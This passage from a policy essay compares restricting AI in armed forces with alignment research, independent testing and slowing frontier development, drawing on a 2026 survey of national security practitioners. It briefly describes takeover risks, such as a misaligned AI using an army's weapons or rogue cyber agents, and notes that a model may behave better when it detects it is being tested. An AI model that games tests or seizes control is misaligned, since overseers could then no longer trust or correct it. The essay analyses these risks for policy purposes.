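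Autonomous weapons get far more official attention than they did when Aguirre called them neglected. Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin report in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* that in 2025 official discussions spread from Geneva to New York and the UN secretary-general published a first report on military AI. An additional person would therefore probably contribute more by working on nuclear warning systems, or on how many machines a single officer may command, than by campaigning for a ban.

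### Four versions of the restriction

How restriction compares with other measures depends on the type of restriction. The table lists four, from mildest to strictest. The third resembles the control limit but is wider, because it also covers AI agents that plan or hack without using a weapon. The fourth is the strict access limit.

| Version | Dangers it addresses | Military cost | Pressure to defect |
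|---|---|---|---|
| Humans alone decide nuclear use | A machine launching by mistake | Almost none | Low, except for a weak nuclear state that fears losing its weapons in a first strike |
| No lethal force without human authorisation | Fast exchanges of fire between machines; massacres that no soldier would carry out | Moderate, and high where jamming cuts off drones | High in wartime |
| No highly autonomous general-purpose AI in armed forces | Takeover using an army's weapons; hidden loyalties; rogue cyber agents | Low now, but rising as agents improve | Moderate now, and high once agents win battles |
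| No frontier models for armed forces | All of the above where the system is a frontier model, plus slanted advice and growing dependence | Very high | Very high |

The nuclear rule is the easiest to get, so extra work on it may achieve little. The United States and China have both accepted the principle. The remaining work is getting the other nuclear powers that have not accepted it to do so, and dealing with software that only warns or advises, which the rule does not cover.

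Requiring a human to authorise lethal force is the most familiar demand, but it is not well suited to reducing existential risk. It would restrict cheap drones whose narrow software could never plan a takeover, but allow a general-purpose model to run a whole campaign as long as a person approved each strike.

The third version comes closest to covering the systems that could help a misaligned AI, but it needs careful drafting. CNAS's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) predicts that armed forces will adopt AI agents over the next few years for everything from logistics and maintenance to offensive cyber operations. Read literally, the rule would ban an agent that orders spare parts as well as one that breaks into foreign networks. A better draft would apply only to agents that can access weapons or attack networks. Armies would give up little by accepting this rule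 now, since few of them depend on such agents yet, but rivals would find it very hard to verify compliance. The rule would also not cover the civilian robots that RAND is worried about.

No major military power seems likely to accept a complete ban on frontier models in its armed forces, so the expected benefit of pursuing one is small, even though a ban would remove the most danger if adopted. Of the four options, the narrower form of the third looks like the best use of extra effort, because it addresses the largest risk and an army can still adopt it without giving up much.

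### What national security practitioners favour

The people who would have to write and follow such rules have given some indication of what they would accept. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 national security practitioners and experts between April and July 2026 for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank. Of these, 87 per cent were serving or had served in the US government, and half of that group had at least ten years' experience.

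The respondents chose which red lines they would propose to prevent escalation or large-scale harm. Ninety-six per cent wanted humans to make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 89 per cent wanted to stop AI from controlling nuclear command systems by itself. Fewer supported red lines against autonomous cyber operations (67 per cent) and lethal autonomy without human authorisation (56 per cent).

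Nobody asked respondents directly about the two stricter versions. The nearest question was which kind of AI system they would prioritise developing. Only 10 per cent chose systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous, the least popular of four combinations. Choosing what to build first is very different from banning it in armies, but the result suggests that a rule against such systems would not take away what most respondents want. Barring frontier models would probably be unpopular, since only 2 per cent thought AI offered the military no significant opportunities.

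The sample was not random. IST recruited people through its own networks and recommendations from other participants, and the researchers acknowledge that the sample may over-represent people who already care about AI policy. The Future of Life Institute funded the survey and partnered with IST on it. The institute also campaigns on the issue, and its *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018), which has more than 5,000 signatures, holds that nobody should ever delegate to a machine the decision to take a human life. IST states that its supporters do not determine its conclusions.

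This matters much more for some answers than for others. IST invited 350 people, so 239 did not complete the survey. If 45 per cent of those 239 would have backed the line on lethal autonomy, its support among everyone invited would have been just under half. On the nuclear question, overall support would still have been about 71 per cent even if only 60 per cent of the people who did not answer had been in favour.

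On treaties, 61 per cent wanted the United States to pursue arms control for AI-enabled weapons, 10 per cent were against and 17 per cent were uncertain. Most of the rest gave conditional answers, and some of these doubted that anyone could enforce an agreement. Yet when respondents rated ways of reducing catastrophic risks from AI, international coordination came last. Testing and evaluation came first, with 74 per cent giving it four or five out of five for effectiveness. (A summary elsewhere in the survey report puts the figures at 79 per cent for testing and 44 per cent for international coordination.)

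A person can sensibly want a treaty without expecting much from it. But the ratings are more useful than the 61 per cent for deciding priorities, because respondents give up nothing by saying yes to arms control. The ratings are a reason for concern for anyone who hopes to reduce risk mainly through an international ban, but they are weaker evidence against a restriction that one country imposes on itself, because that needs no coordination.

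The respondents' fears also only partly match what restriction would address. When they ranked AI threats to US national security, 72 per cent put misuse by adversaries, for example to make biological or cyber weapons, in their top three. Only 39 per cent included humans gradually ceding control to AI. Among specifically military risks, they worried most about AI speeding up decisions beyond what human commanders can handle. Requiring a person to authorise each strike would not remove that danger if the person had three seconds to decide.

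### Alignment research

Solving alignment would remove the danger of a hostile AI everywhere, including in companies and civilian robots that military restrictions don't cover. It would do nothing to stop a president from using obedient robots against parliament, and little to stop two armies with obedient AI from escalating a conflict. Restricting military access helps with some of these dangers even if alignment turns out to be easy.

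Restricting military AI and researching alignment depend on each other to reduce the risk of takeover. Withholding weapons mostly delays the danger, which helps most if researchers use the time to work on alignment. Suppose a restriction gives them four years. If they have a 10 per cent chance of solving alignment each year, they have a 34 per cent chance of solving it within the four years. If society neglects alignment and the yearly chance is 2 per cent, the four-year chance falls to 8 per cent.

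AI companies already fund much alignment work, partly because they need models that customers can trust. An extra alignment researcher may therefore add less than the size of the problem suggests. But companies have less reason to study what happens to a model after a military trains it to deceive and attack. A researcher who studied this would help with both alignment and military risk.

### Independent testing before military use

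Unlike most restrictions, testing is something a country can adopt on its own without becoming weaker. An army may fight better if it rejects unreliable systems. Testing can also cover decision support, which a control limit largely does not cover.

In written answers to the IST survey, respondents complained that the US government could not check AI systems itself and had to trust suppliers' claims. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, and Philip Reiner, IST's chief executive, argue in the foreword that the country would gain more from building the capacity to check these systems, inside and outside government, than from putting more resources into the race for capability.

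Tests are least reliable for the danger that matters most for AI takeover, because a model that detects a test may behave better than it would in a war. Someone also needs the power to keep a system that fails its tests out of service. The Pentagon's new board can waive any requirement that is not in statute, so a testing rule would have little force unless it were law.

Testing and restriction would work better together. Congress could bar advanced AI from controlling the use of force until independent testers had approved that system for that use. The armed forces would then have a reason to pay for good tests, and a model that nobody knew how to test would stay out of weapons. But officials might come to treat a pass as proof of safety, even for a system capable of recognising that it was being tested.

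### Slowing frontier development

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 people working at frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Tkeshelashvili et al.). Slower progress would reduce the danger from both civilian and military systems, and would lengthen the period in which keeping weapons away from AI makes a difference.

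Slowing AI development as a whole would demand a far greater sacrifice than a military restriction, because everyone who stood to gain from better medicine or cheaper software would have to wait. Companies as well as governments would be tempted to cheat. But inspectors can find a large computing centre much more easily than a forbidden program inside a military headquarters. If a general slowdown were as achievable as a narrow limit on armed agents, it would clearly deserve effort first.

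Restriction probably should not be a priority at present. In the IST survey, 32 per cent of respondents leaned towards safety over speed, 29 per cent leaned the other way, and 38 per cent wanted a balance. Support for putting safety first is therefore much weaker than even the support for requiring a human decision on lethal force. A government could also keep AI agents away from its weapons this year while still debating the pace of development.

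### Who should work on it

The fifth premise is too strong if it means that keeping AI from militaries should come before everything else. Independent testing is at least as promising, covers more military uses, and doesn't require other countries to agree. The premise is more convincing for a narrow rule on armed AI agents and for small, neglected work such as talks between nuclear powers.

Whether restriction should be a priority also depends on a person's skills. A machine-learning researcher who left alignment to campaign for a treaty would stop using rare skills to join a crowded debate. A retired missile officer, or a lawyer who has drafted defence bills, could do little for alignment but might be one of a few dozen people able to write a rule on AI agents that a general would accept.
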